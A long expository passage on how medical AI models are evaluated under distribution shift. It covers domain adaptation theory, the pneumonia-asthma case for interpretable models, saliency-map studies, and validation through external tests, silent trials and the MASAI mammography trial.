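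If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the labelled cases, the set contains the correct diagnosis with at least 90% probability. This holds even for a bad model, although its sets may be too large to be useful. But the 90% is an average over patients. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 94% of group A and 54% of group B, the average is 90% when group A makes up 90% of patients, but only 74% when the groups are equal in size. Weighting the labelled cases by Q(x)/P(x) restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the developer knows the weights and there is overlap.

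### Estimating accuracy without new diagnoses

Under label shift, the weights are Q(y)/P(y), and a hospital can estimate them from the model's alarm rate. The earlier model, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, flags 37.2% of patients on a ward where 34% are ill. At a new site it flags 10.8%. If q is the share of patients there who are ill, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.108, so q is 1%.

But covariate shift could produce the same alarm rate. For simplicity, suppose that the model's only input is whether a patient has a particular sign, and that it flags everyone who does. The sign might be rarer at the new site because the disease is rarer, or it might be rarer but still carry the same risk:

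| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Patients who are ill | 1% | 13.7% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Alarms that are correct | 8% | 82% |

The unlabelled data are identical in the two columns, so no calculation from them can show which column is right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the familiar data and the new inputs, we can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy only if our assumptions allow just one relation between the new inputs and their labels. If we knew every model's accuracy, we could change a model's answer on a single input and tell from the change in accuracy which answer is more often right there. Doing this for every input would give us the best model.

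Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses a model's confidence in each answer. If the model is wrong on 10% of held-out cases, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below. If 25% of the new cases fall below the same level, it predicts 75% accuracy on them. This assumes that the link between low confidence and error stays about the same.

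For ImageNet photographs with natural shifts, such as the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the other methods. Garg and colleagues also tested the method on new subtypes of familiar categories, where the average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points for familiar subtypes. The method is therefore less reliable when overlap fails, which is also when a hospital would find it most useful.

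Another method trains two copies of a model and estimates the error from how often they disagree on new cases. This could miss a shortcut that both copies have learned. For example, two networks that both use the hospital to predict pneumonia might agree and still be wrong.

### A bound that allows the labels to change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. They consider a class of models for a yes-or-no task and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

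R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d̂ + 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The terms on the right are:

- **R_P(h)** is the model's error on familiar data, which a held-out test estimates.
- **½d̂** measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to these models. For any two models in the class, compare how often they disagree on familiar cases and on new ones. This term is the largest change for any pair.
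- **The square root** allows for error in estimating d̂ from m unlabelled cases from each setting. The number v, known as the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is.
- **λ** is the lowest total that any one model in the class can achieve when its error rates on familiar and new data are added together.

As an example of the bound, suppose the class contains only the two models from the previous section, one that follows feature A and one that follows feature B, and ignore sampling error. Both have an error of 10% on familiar data. They disagree on 18% of familiar cases and 50% of new ones, so ½d̂ is 32%. The A model is wrong on 10% of cases in both settings, so λ is 20%. The bound is then 62% for both models, although the true error on new cases is 10% for the A model and 50% for the B model. They get the same bound because the only term that depends on the individual model is its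 error on familiar data.

Calculating λ requires labels from the new setting, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. Suppose half the new patients are ill and features A and B no longer have anything to do with the disease. The unlabelled data would look exactly the same as if they still did. Each model would be wrong on half the new cases and λ would be 60%, but the other terms would not change. Someone with enough new labels to measure λ could measure the model's own error instead.

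The other terms can also make the bound too loose to use. With 10,000 unlabelled cases from each setting, δ = 0.05 and a VC dimension of only 10, the square-root term adds about 57 percentage points to the bound. If the class includes networks that can tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, ½d̂ is close to 100%. The bound is more useful for explaining what transfer depends on than for certifying a particular model.

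Some methods try to reduce d̂ by training a network to represent both settings' inputs in the same way. This can increase λ. For example, representing two hospitals' images in the same way can remove information about the disease. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best achievable joint error was much higher with one such method's features than with those of an ordinary pre-trained network.

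*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that learning a model for a new setting without labels from it requires some assumptions about how that setting relates to the old one. The paper considers three: inputs in the two settings are similar, some model in the class does well in both, and the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee success for any learning method. The paper also describes pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data. Reweighting that data greatly improves learning in one task and seriously harms it in the other.

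An unchanged relation between inputs and labels is not enough for a test result to carry over to new conditions. It helps only with inputs for which we have learned the right answer, and a finite sample may include few of the inputs that matter under the new conditions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these can be unlabelled cases from the new site, which are usually cheaper to collect.

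### Knowing which causes differ

Another approach is to specify which of the processes that produce the data have changed. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) develops a theory of transportability, which covers when researchers can apply an experimental result to a different population. In one of its examples, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older.

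Their diagram for this example has three arrows: from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often, from age to outcome and from treatment to outcome. A square marker pointing at age shows that the two cities differ in how old people are. There is no marker pointing at the outcome, which means that people of the same age are assumed to respond to treatment in the same way in both cities. The effect in New York is then

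P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where z is age, an asterisk means New York, and do(x) means that researchers set the treatment instead of letting patients choose it. This is reweighting again, but the diagram gives the reason for it.

The same calculation can fail if z is only a stand-in for age. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead. A treatment cures 80% of young people and 40% of old people. In Los Angeles, half the people are old, and 80% of old people but 20% of young people have high language skill. The cure rate there is then 60% overall, 48% among people with high skill and 72% among the rest. In New York, 68% of people have high skill, so reweighting the Los Angeles rates by skill predicts a cure rate of 56%.

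This prediction is wrong under either of two natural explanations. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, the true rate is still 60%. If skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, 80% of New Yorkers must be old and the true rate is 48%. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from data on language skill alone, so they need outside knowledge about where the difference comes from.

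The same reasoning applies to diagnostic models. A new scanner changes how a disease appears in an image, and a new definition of sepsis changes the label. If every process might have changed, the diagram has a marker on every variable and the old results provide no information about the new setting.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that only the link between the label and a known nuisance, such as the hospital, changes. Its method can reweight the training data to remove this link. In Zech and colleagues' pooled X-rays, each pneumonia image from NIH would count about 8.5 times and each one from Mount Sinai about 0.3 times. The method then learns features such that also knowing the nuisance would not improve the prediction. Puli and colleagues prove that a model built on these features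 does at least as well as predicting from overall prevalence alone, however the link changes. The proof requires every value of the nuisance to occur with every label, which is a form of overlap.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

Developers often do not know which features will be unreliable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to identify them by comparing several training environments, such as different hospitals. It selects features Φ and a final classifier w that minimise the total error, on the condition that no other classifier using those features would do better at any one hospital. If the scanner predicts pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, its best weight differs between them, so a model that uses the scanner should fail this condition.

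According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), the method works only if the unreliable correlations vary between the training environments and the useful ones do not. The method would not remove the chest-drain shortcut if drains accompanied pneumothorax equally often at every training hospital.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that in the linear case they study, IRM needs more training environments than there are features whose relation to the label varies. With 30 such features, a developer needs data from at least 31 hospitals. With 30 or fewer, the best solution under IRM uses unreliable features and has a lower error at the training hospitals than a model that uses only the reliable ones, so a held-out test at those hospitals would favour the wrong model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021)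 describes other settings in which IRM fails even with infinitely many training environments.

The result for non-linear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only reliable features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. It gives the same answers as the ideal model on all but a tiny share of familiar cases, a share that shrinks exponentially as the number of unreliable features grows. At a hospital that differs enough from the others, it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly every case. If the unreliable correlations reverse strongly enough, it is almost always wrong.

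The proof shows that such a model exists and can score well under IRM, but not that training would normally produce it. Training environments that covered the full range of future conditions would rule it out, though Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then work just as well as IRM.

### What success under every shift would prove

A model that did well under enough different shifts would have to contain knowledge of causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for agents, meaning any systems that choose between decisions. An agent's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible. If the regret is low under a large enough set of shifts, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment, which describes which variables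 influence which, and by how much. The causal model becomes exact as the regret falls to zero.

The proof recovers the causal model by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a treatment helps patients under condition 1 and harms them under condition 2. A tester presents different mixtures of the two. If an optimal agent switches to treating everyone once 25% of cases are from condition 1, the benefits and harms balance at that point, so the benefit under condition 1 must be three times the harm under condition 2. Repeating this for enough mixtures reveals the whole causal model.

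The theorem has demanding requirements:

- The agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions, which are changes that fix, shift or otherwise alter a variable without regard to the others. These include changes to variables that the agent can't observe.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the result. Reading an X-ray fits this description, but managing a patient's treatment over several days does not.
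- The best decision must depend on how common different conditions are. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments in which some causes never affect the best decision.

A finite test can't establish the first requirement. If there are only 20 yes-or-no variables, and a tester can leave each one alone, reverse it or fix it at either value, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, before counting mixtures. Testing a model at ten hospitals covers ten shifts, and each may change many variables in unknown ways. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still learn some causal knowledge, but a good average at ten hospitals doesn't show which causal relationships the model has learned.

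Newer results extend this work to agents that pursue goals over several steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can reliably achieve sequences of many goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. For an agent that can handle goals of up to n steps and fails at most a share δ more often than the best possible agent, the error in a recovered probability p is at most

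√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 7.5 percentage points. For n = 1 the formula gives no limit. A separate theorem shows that agents concerned only with immediate results need not have learned anything about how the environment works. The main theorem also assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, so it doesn't show that the agent would succeed if the rules changed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes other assumptions, including the assumption that the agent can observe everything.

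Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about a system in a new setting from its behaviour in a familiar one. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two different causal models of the disease fit everything observed so far, but they predict different results for these patients:

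| Patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

A system that relies on the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one that relies on the second would choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact criterion for when an observer can rule out a decision, and it is easier to meet if the new condition was already common in the familiar data. Here, 40% of current patients have the blood pressure in question, but this is not enough to rule out either treatment. Observing more of the current patients would not help, because both causal models predict the same results for them.

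## Does knowing how a model works add anything that testing cannot?

Watching a medical AI choose treatments may never reveal which causal model of the disease it relies on, but inspecting its internal workings might, if people could understand them. This gives hospitals a reason to prefer models that people can understand, but if those models are less accurate, the preference could harm patients.

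### The case for relying on tested results

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Defenders of opaque models argue that hospitals should treat a model the same way and use it if careful testing shows it is accurate. They say that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand how it works would mean more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary tests.

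Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and they developed cancer more often than the comparison group did.

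Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, staff can trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without following the calculation. Evidence of reliability can come from checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether results hold when the model is changed, a record of past use, and expert judgement.

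Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining an opaque model only shifts the question of trust to the explanation. If a second program produces the explanation, a doctor needs a reason to believe that it describes the model correctly, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect.

Rudin also distrusts such explanations but draws the opposite conclusion. An explanation that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and one that matched it perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different features. ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest, with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

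Rudin proposes using models simple enough to read. Durán and Jongsma's argument about explanations doesn't apply to these models, because there is no second program to trust. They object instead that restricting medicine to readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI.

How much accuracy a hospital would lose by using a simple model depends on the data. Rudin writes that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past crimes, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance by more than that. In the heart-risk study in England, by contrast, the deep learning model beat the traditional formula for every disease, though that formula was not necessarily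 the best readable model for those records.

Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Even someone who puts accuracy first could accept this rule. A weaker version would require companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

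In a randomised drug trial, researchers fix the compound and the dose and let chance decide who receives them, so a large enough difference in outcomes shows what the drug does to patients. In a held-out test, the model makes predictions about patients whose treatment is already over, so nobody acts on the predictions. The test is more like an early laboratory result than a trial, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. To match the evidence for an approved drug, researchers would have to let doctors act on a model's output and then compare patients' outcomes.

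We also have better reason to expect a drug to work in new places. Even if nobody knows how a drug works, it acts on human biology, which is much the same in New York and Indiana. A pneumonia model that detects which hospital an X-ray came from depends on that hospital's practices, such as which patients it X-rays with portable machines. We can assume that a drug's mechanism stays the same without knowing what it is. But we don't know whether an opaque model relies on biology or on how a hospital works, so we don't know which has to stay the same for the model to keep working.

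Drugs sometimes fail to transfer too, so the difference is one of degree. Patients in ordinary clinics are often older than trial participants or have more illnesses. Codeine does little for people whose bodies convert very little of it into morphine. Antibiotics stop working when bacteria become resistant, which resembles concept shift.

Regulators deal with this partly by approving drugs for particular uses, and defenders of opaque models propose similar limits. A hospital would use a model only for tasks researchers had tested it on, and would keep checking its accuracy. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions. They mention that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. Calling a system reliable is therefore not very informative unless the claim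 specifies a place and a task.

### The rule about asthma

The best-known case for examining how a model works comes from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

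The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when they asked the project's doctors about this, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them, often directly to intensive care, and this care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

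Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because a hospital might have sent asthma patients home without the care that kept their risk low.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They assumed it had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew ways to correct that, such as retraining it without asthma patients. But they worried that it might have learned other patterns they could not see. For instance, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one number.

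Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom had died. The model has a graph for each feature, which converts a value such as age into a risk score. It adds these scores to the scores for ten pairs of features and converts the total into a probability. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque model made of many decision trees.

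The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. Its graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death too, probably for similar reasons. The rule-based model had not revealed these two patterns in the 1990s. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned them, which is plausible, but he is inferring this from other models trained on the same data.

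### What reading the model added

A held-out test could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model actually scores better on such a test if it learns the pattern.

A model can score better on a held-out test and still lead to more deaths when a hospital acts on it. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with the usual intensive care and 20% would die at home. One model predicts a 5% risk for them and another predicts 20%. Of 1,000 asthma patients in the test set, 50 die, so the first model looks perfectly calibrated and the second appears to overestimate the risk fourfold. If the hospital then trusts the first model and sends 1,000 such patients home, 200 die, which is 150 more than would have died with intensive care.

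In the earlier notation, the test measures P(y | x) under the usual care, but the decision depends on P(y | do(home), x). Testing at another hospital wouldn't help if doctors there also gave asthma patients intensive care. Adding treatment records would help only if some comparable asthma patients had gone without that care, because otherwise there is no overlap.

Defenders of opaque models can reply that the model made no mistake, since it correctly predicted deaths under standard care. Caruana largely agrees. An insurer setting prices should use the asthma pattern, because asthma patients die less often when they receive standard care. But using the prediction to decide who gets that care would be a mistake.

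Someone who thought carefully about where the data came from might have seen this danger without reading any model. The researchers learned which patients were at risk by reading the rules, but they still needed doctors to explain why the rule was dangerous.

A randomised trial could have revealed the harm, but only after some patients had suffered it. It might also have needed to be very large. Suppose asthma patients make up 5% of all patients, and following the model raises their death rate from 5% to 20%. The overall death rate rises by only 0.75 percentage points, from 10.9% to about 11.7%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the model also lowered everyone else's death rate by 0.8 points, the overall rates would be about equal and a trial of any size would miss the harm.

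Researchers who already suspected a problem with asthma could compare only the asthma patients. They would need about 73 asthma patients in each group, so they would have to enroll about 1,500 patients per group. If they had no such suspicion, they could check all 46 features in the pneumonia data, but at the usual 5% significance level they should expect about two false alarms even if the model harmed nobody.

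Reading a model has limits too. In the graph for age, the risk of death jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement, and that the second might be an artefact or arise because doctors treat very old patients differently. The graph can't show which explanation is right. They also trained a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict readmission to hospital. They showed the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model.

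Correcting a readable model also requires knowledge from outside the data. An expert can set the effect of asthma to zero or make it positive, but the records don't show how many asthma patients would die at home. According to Caruana, deleting asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem either. A model might still learn part of the pattern from related features such as wheezing.

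### Do explanations find such errors?

Nobody can read a large image network in this way, so developers often add explanations after training. The most common is a saliency map, or heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Rudin objects that this shows which parts of the image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, the heat maps explaining the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph of a dog were almost identical.

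Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on networks with known faults. For instance, they added a hospital's tag to all the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty age category, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if, when they added it to X-rays the network had placed in other categories, the network switched more than 85% of them to pre-puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

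Heat maps could confirm that a network relied on a tag or stripes if the tester already suspected this and examined images that contained them. They were less effective for blur. When testers saw only ordinary images, none of the methods reliably distinguished faulty networks from sound ones. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a tag when it didn't.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants detect the faulty networks if they hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts. Only one kind helped those who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. That kind measures how much a network responds to a concept the user chooses in advance. A radiologist who doesn't suspect a shortcut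 would face the same difficulty, although the participants weren't clinicians judging medical images.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But people found several of the shortcuts in medical images without any explanation method. They noticed the chest drains and the emergency department's inverted colours by looking through the X-rays.

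### Heat maps at a new hospital

Marzyeh Ghassemi and others argue that current explanations give false reassurance about individual patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar criticism from Babic and colleagues, who say such explanations produce "ersatz understanding". If these critics are right, heat maps should look about as plausible when a model is wrong as when it is correct.

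In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this. They trained two networks on the NIH chest X-rays and evaluated them on held-out NIH patients and on patients from Stanford and Hanoi. They measured a heat map's plausibility by dividing the share of its highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. They then compared how well this ratio and the network's own confidence separated correct alarms from false ones. The table shows the results for one network, DenseNet-121, with AUCs in the last two rows.

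| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were false | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Separating them by confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Separating them by heat map | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The heat maps were useful only in Hanoi, and even there, confidence scores worked better. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector on NIH data that combined the heat map measure and confidence scores. For both networks, the results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUC from including the heat maps. In Hanoi, including them made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. In the NIH data, at the same confidence, alarms whose heat maps were more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be false, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be correct.

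The results were poor partly because a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, so its heat map is in the right place. The maps were also imprecise. For 58% of findings on Stanford images, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's heat map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside that area for 89% of findings.

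The study tested only one way of summarising a heat map, and that method would have counted a map centred on a chest drain as plausible. A radiologist might have recognised the problem, but no radiologists used the maps in this study. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. Evidence that clinicians benefit from explanations is also scarce. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of models for kidney disease, found no study that had fully validated its explanations with clinicians.

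Ordinary testing revealed a much larger problem. DenseNet-121, using thresholds chosen at NIH, detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC at Stanford was 0.83. A hospital could detect this drop with a modest number of labelled X-rays and then choose a new threshold.

### What each side has to concede

Anyone who relies on testing has to accept that the asthma pattern would pass any test, including external validation, on patients who received the usual care. A trial might miss it too, unless someone knew which patients to examine. Durán and Jongsma already accept part of this, since they allow that transparency can help show that a model is reliable. They also say that trusting a result is not enough to justify acting on it. Two doctors might accept the same prediction that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, but disagree about whether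 to give antibiotics before symptoms appear.

Advocates of readable models have to accept that people may read a model and still miss its faults. Epic says its customers could see the full formula of its first sepsis model, including its use of antibiotic orders. Hospitals still used the model widely, and outside researchers had to check it against patient records to show how badly it performed.

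A hospital that can't inspect how its model works can still ask how the patients in the training data were treated, and whether using the model would change that treatment. For the pneumonia model, the answers would have been enough to rule out using its predictions directly to decide which patients to send home. A hospital that buys a proprietary model may need the developer's help to answer the first question, but it can answer the second itself.

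## What kind and amount of testing has justified relying on a medical model?

Asking how doctors treated the training patients can rule a model out, but it can't show that a model works. To show that it works, a hospital needs more than the developer's held-out test. Researchers can test a model at outside hospitals, run it on live data without showing staff its output, check it on local cases, compare patients' outcomes in a randomised trial, and monitor it once staff are using it. Few models go through all these stages.

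### Testing at other hospitals

External validation revealed flaws in both the pneumonia model that recognised the hospital and Epic's first sepsis model. It might not reveal a shortcut that works at most hospitals, such as relying on chest drains. Tests on stored images could not have revealed the slow internet connections in Thai clinics.

The number of outside hospitals needed to test a model depends on how much the results vary. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found an average AUC of 0.77. For a new group, the 95% prediction intervals ran from 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUC and from 23 to 189 actual deaths for every 100 the model predicted. Even after 24 tests, a new hospital could not tell whether the model would overestimate or underestimate its patients'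 risk.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. The definition of a correct answer can also vary. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. Good, consistent results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring but would not guarantee that the model works at the next hospital or in later years.

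This is an argument against calling a model "validated" without saying where and when. It doesn't rule out relying on a model at a particular hospital, which only needs evidence about its own patients.

### Running a model silently

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on live patient data and records its outputs without showing them to clinicians. For example, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay at a children's hospital. In a six-month silent trial, the researchers compared its predictions for 1,052 admissions with the actual lengths of stay.

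According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a silent trial can measure a model's accuracy, both locally and for different groups of patients, and how often it would raise an alert. A silent trial of Epic's first sepsis model could have shown Michigan that most of the model's alerts would be false. In Thailand, a silent trial could have shown that images would be rejected and, if it used the clinics' own connections, that uploads would be slow. It would not have shown how rejections affected patients, because no patient would have had to travel because of one.

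A silent trial would also miss the asthma problem. Clinicians who can't see a model's predictions keep treating patients as before, so asthma patients would still get intensive care.

A review led by Adelaide University found huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and what they measure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that clear guidelines are lacking. A buyer told that a model passed a silent trial therefore needs to ask what result would have counted as a failure.

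### A local test set of 400 X-rays

A hospital can get a quicker answer by testing a model on its own stored cases. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, in *The Challenge Dataset*, did this with 410 chest X-rays from a community hospital system in Ontario. Of these, 250 were recent images and 160 were chosen because they might be difficult for a model or because an error would be dangerous. The chosen images included 40 with critical findings and 40 with pneumothoraces, half of which had a chest drain. A set like this could reveal that a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, which a random sample might hide.

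The researchers tested an outside developer's model that flags abnormal X-rays. The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%, but on the 250 recent images the model achieved 75.2% and 82.9%. It flagged only 21 of the 40 images with critical findings, and it missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. Part of the gap may exist because the model looks for ten kinds of abnormality and the hospital's labels may have included others, but the hospital would have had to deal with the missed cases either way.

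A set this small can detect a large drop in performance but not a small one. If a model's true sensitivity is 95%, testing it on 68 abnormal images gives an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity is above 85%. An equal chance of showing that it is above 90% requires 203 abnormal images. Comparisons between subgroups of the set can miss even large differences. If a model found 18 of the 20 pneumothoraces with a drain and 12 of the 20 without, the difference of 30 percentage points would not be statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.06).

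The 410 images are about 1% of the 40,000 that the site takes each year. Sanayei and colleagues suggest 1% a year as a rule of thumb for how fast a site could collect such a set, though they have not checked it elsewhere. The number of images a site needs depends on the precision it wants, not on how many it takes each year, so a clinic that takes 4,000 X-rays a year would still need about 400, or 10% of its total, for the same precision.

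Testing on consecutive cases takes far more of them when the disease is rare. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. A screening programme that finds cancer in five of every 1,000 women would need 20,000 to 40,000 mammograms to reach that number. The programme could instead pick known cancers from its archive, but it would then have to recalculate the share of alarms that are correct, using its actual cancer rate.

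### The MASAI trial

None of these tests measures whether patients do better when clinicians use a model. The strongest evidence on this question for an opaque system comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. MASAI tested whether software could be used to select which mammograms need a second reader.

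*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each mammogram scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists viewed after reading the image themselves.

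The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These include cancers that screening missed, so their number is a good check on whether dropping the second reader caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines these with the earlier results and with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

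| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than screening without AI, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Lund University also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly did. This took about 100,000 women because fewer than two in every 1,000 had an interval cancer.

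Interpreting these results doesn't require knowing how Transpara scores a mammogram. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups were alike apart from how radiologists read their mammograms. If the software had given low scores to many dangerous cancers because of some shortcut, and the single readers had missed them, interval cancers should have increased. The trial also ran in the programme that would use the software, with the same machines and radiologists. Like a drug trial, it measured outcomes after clinicians had acted on the software's output.

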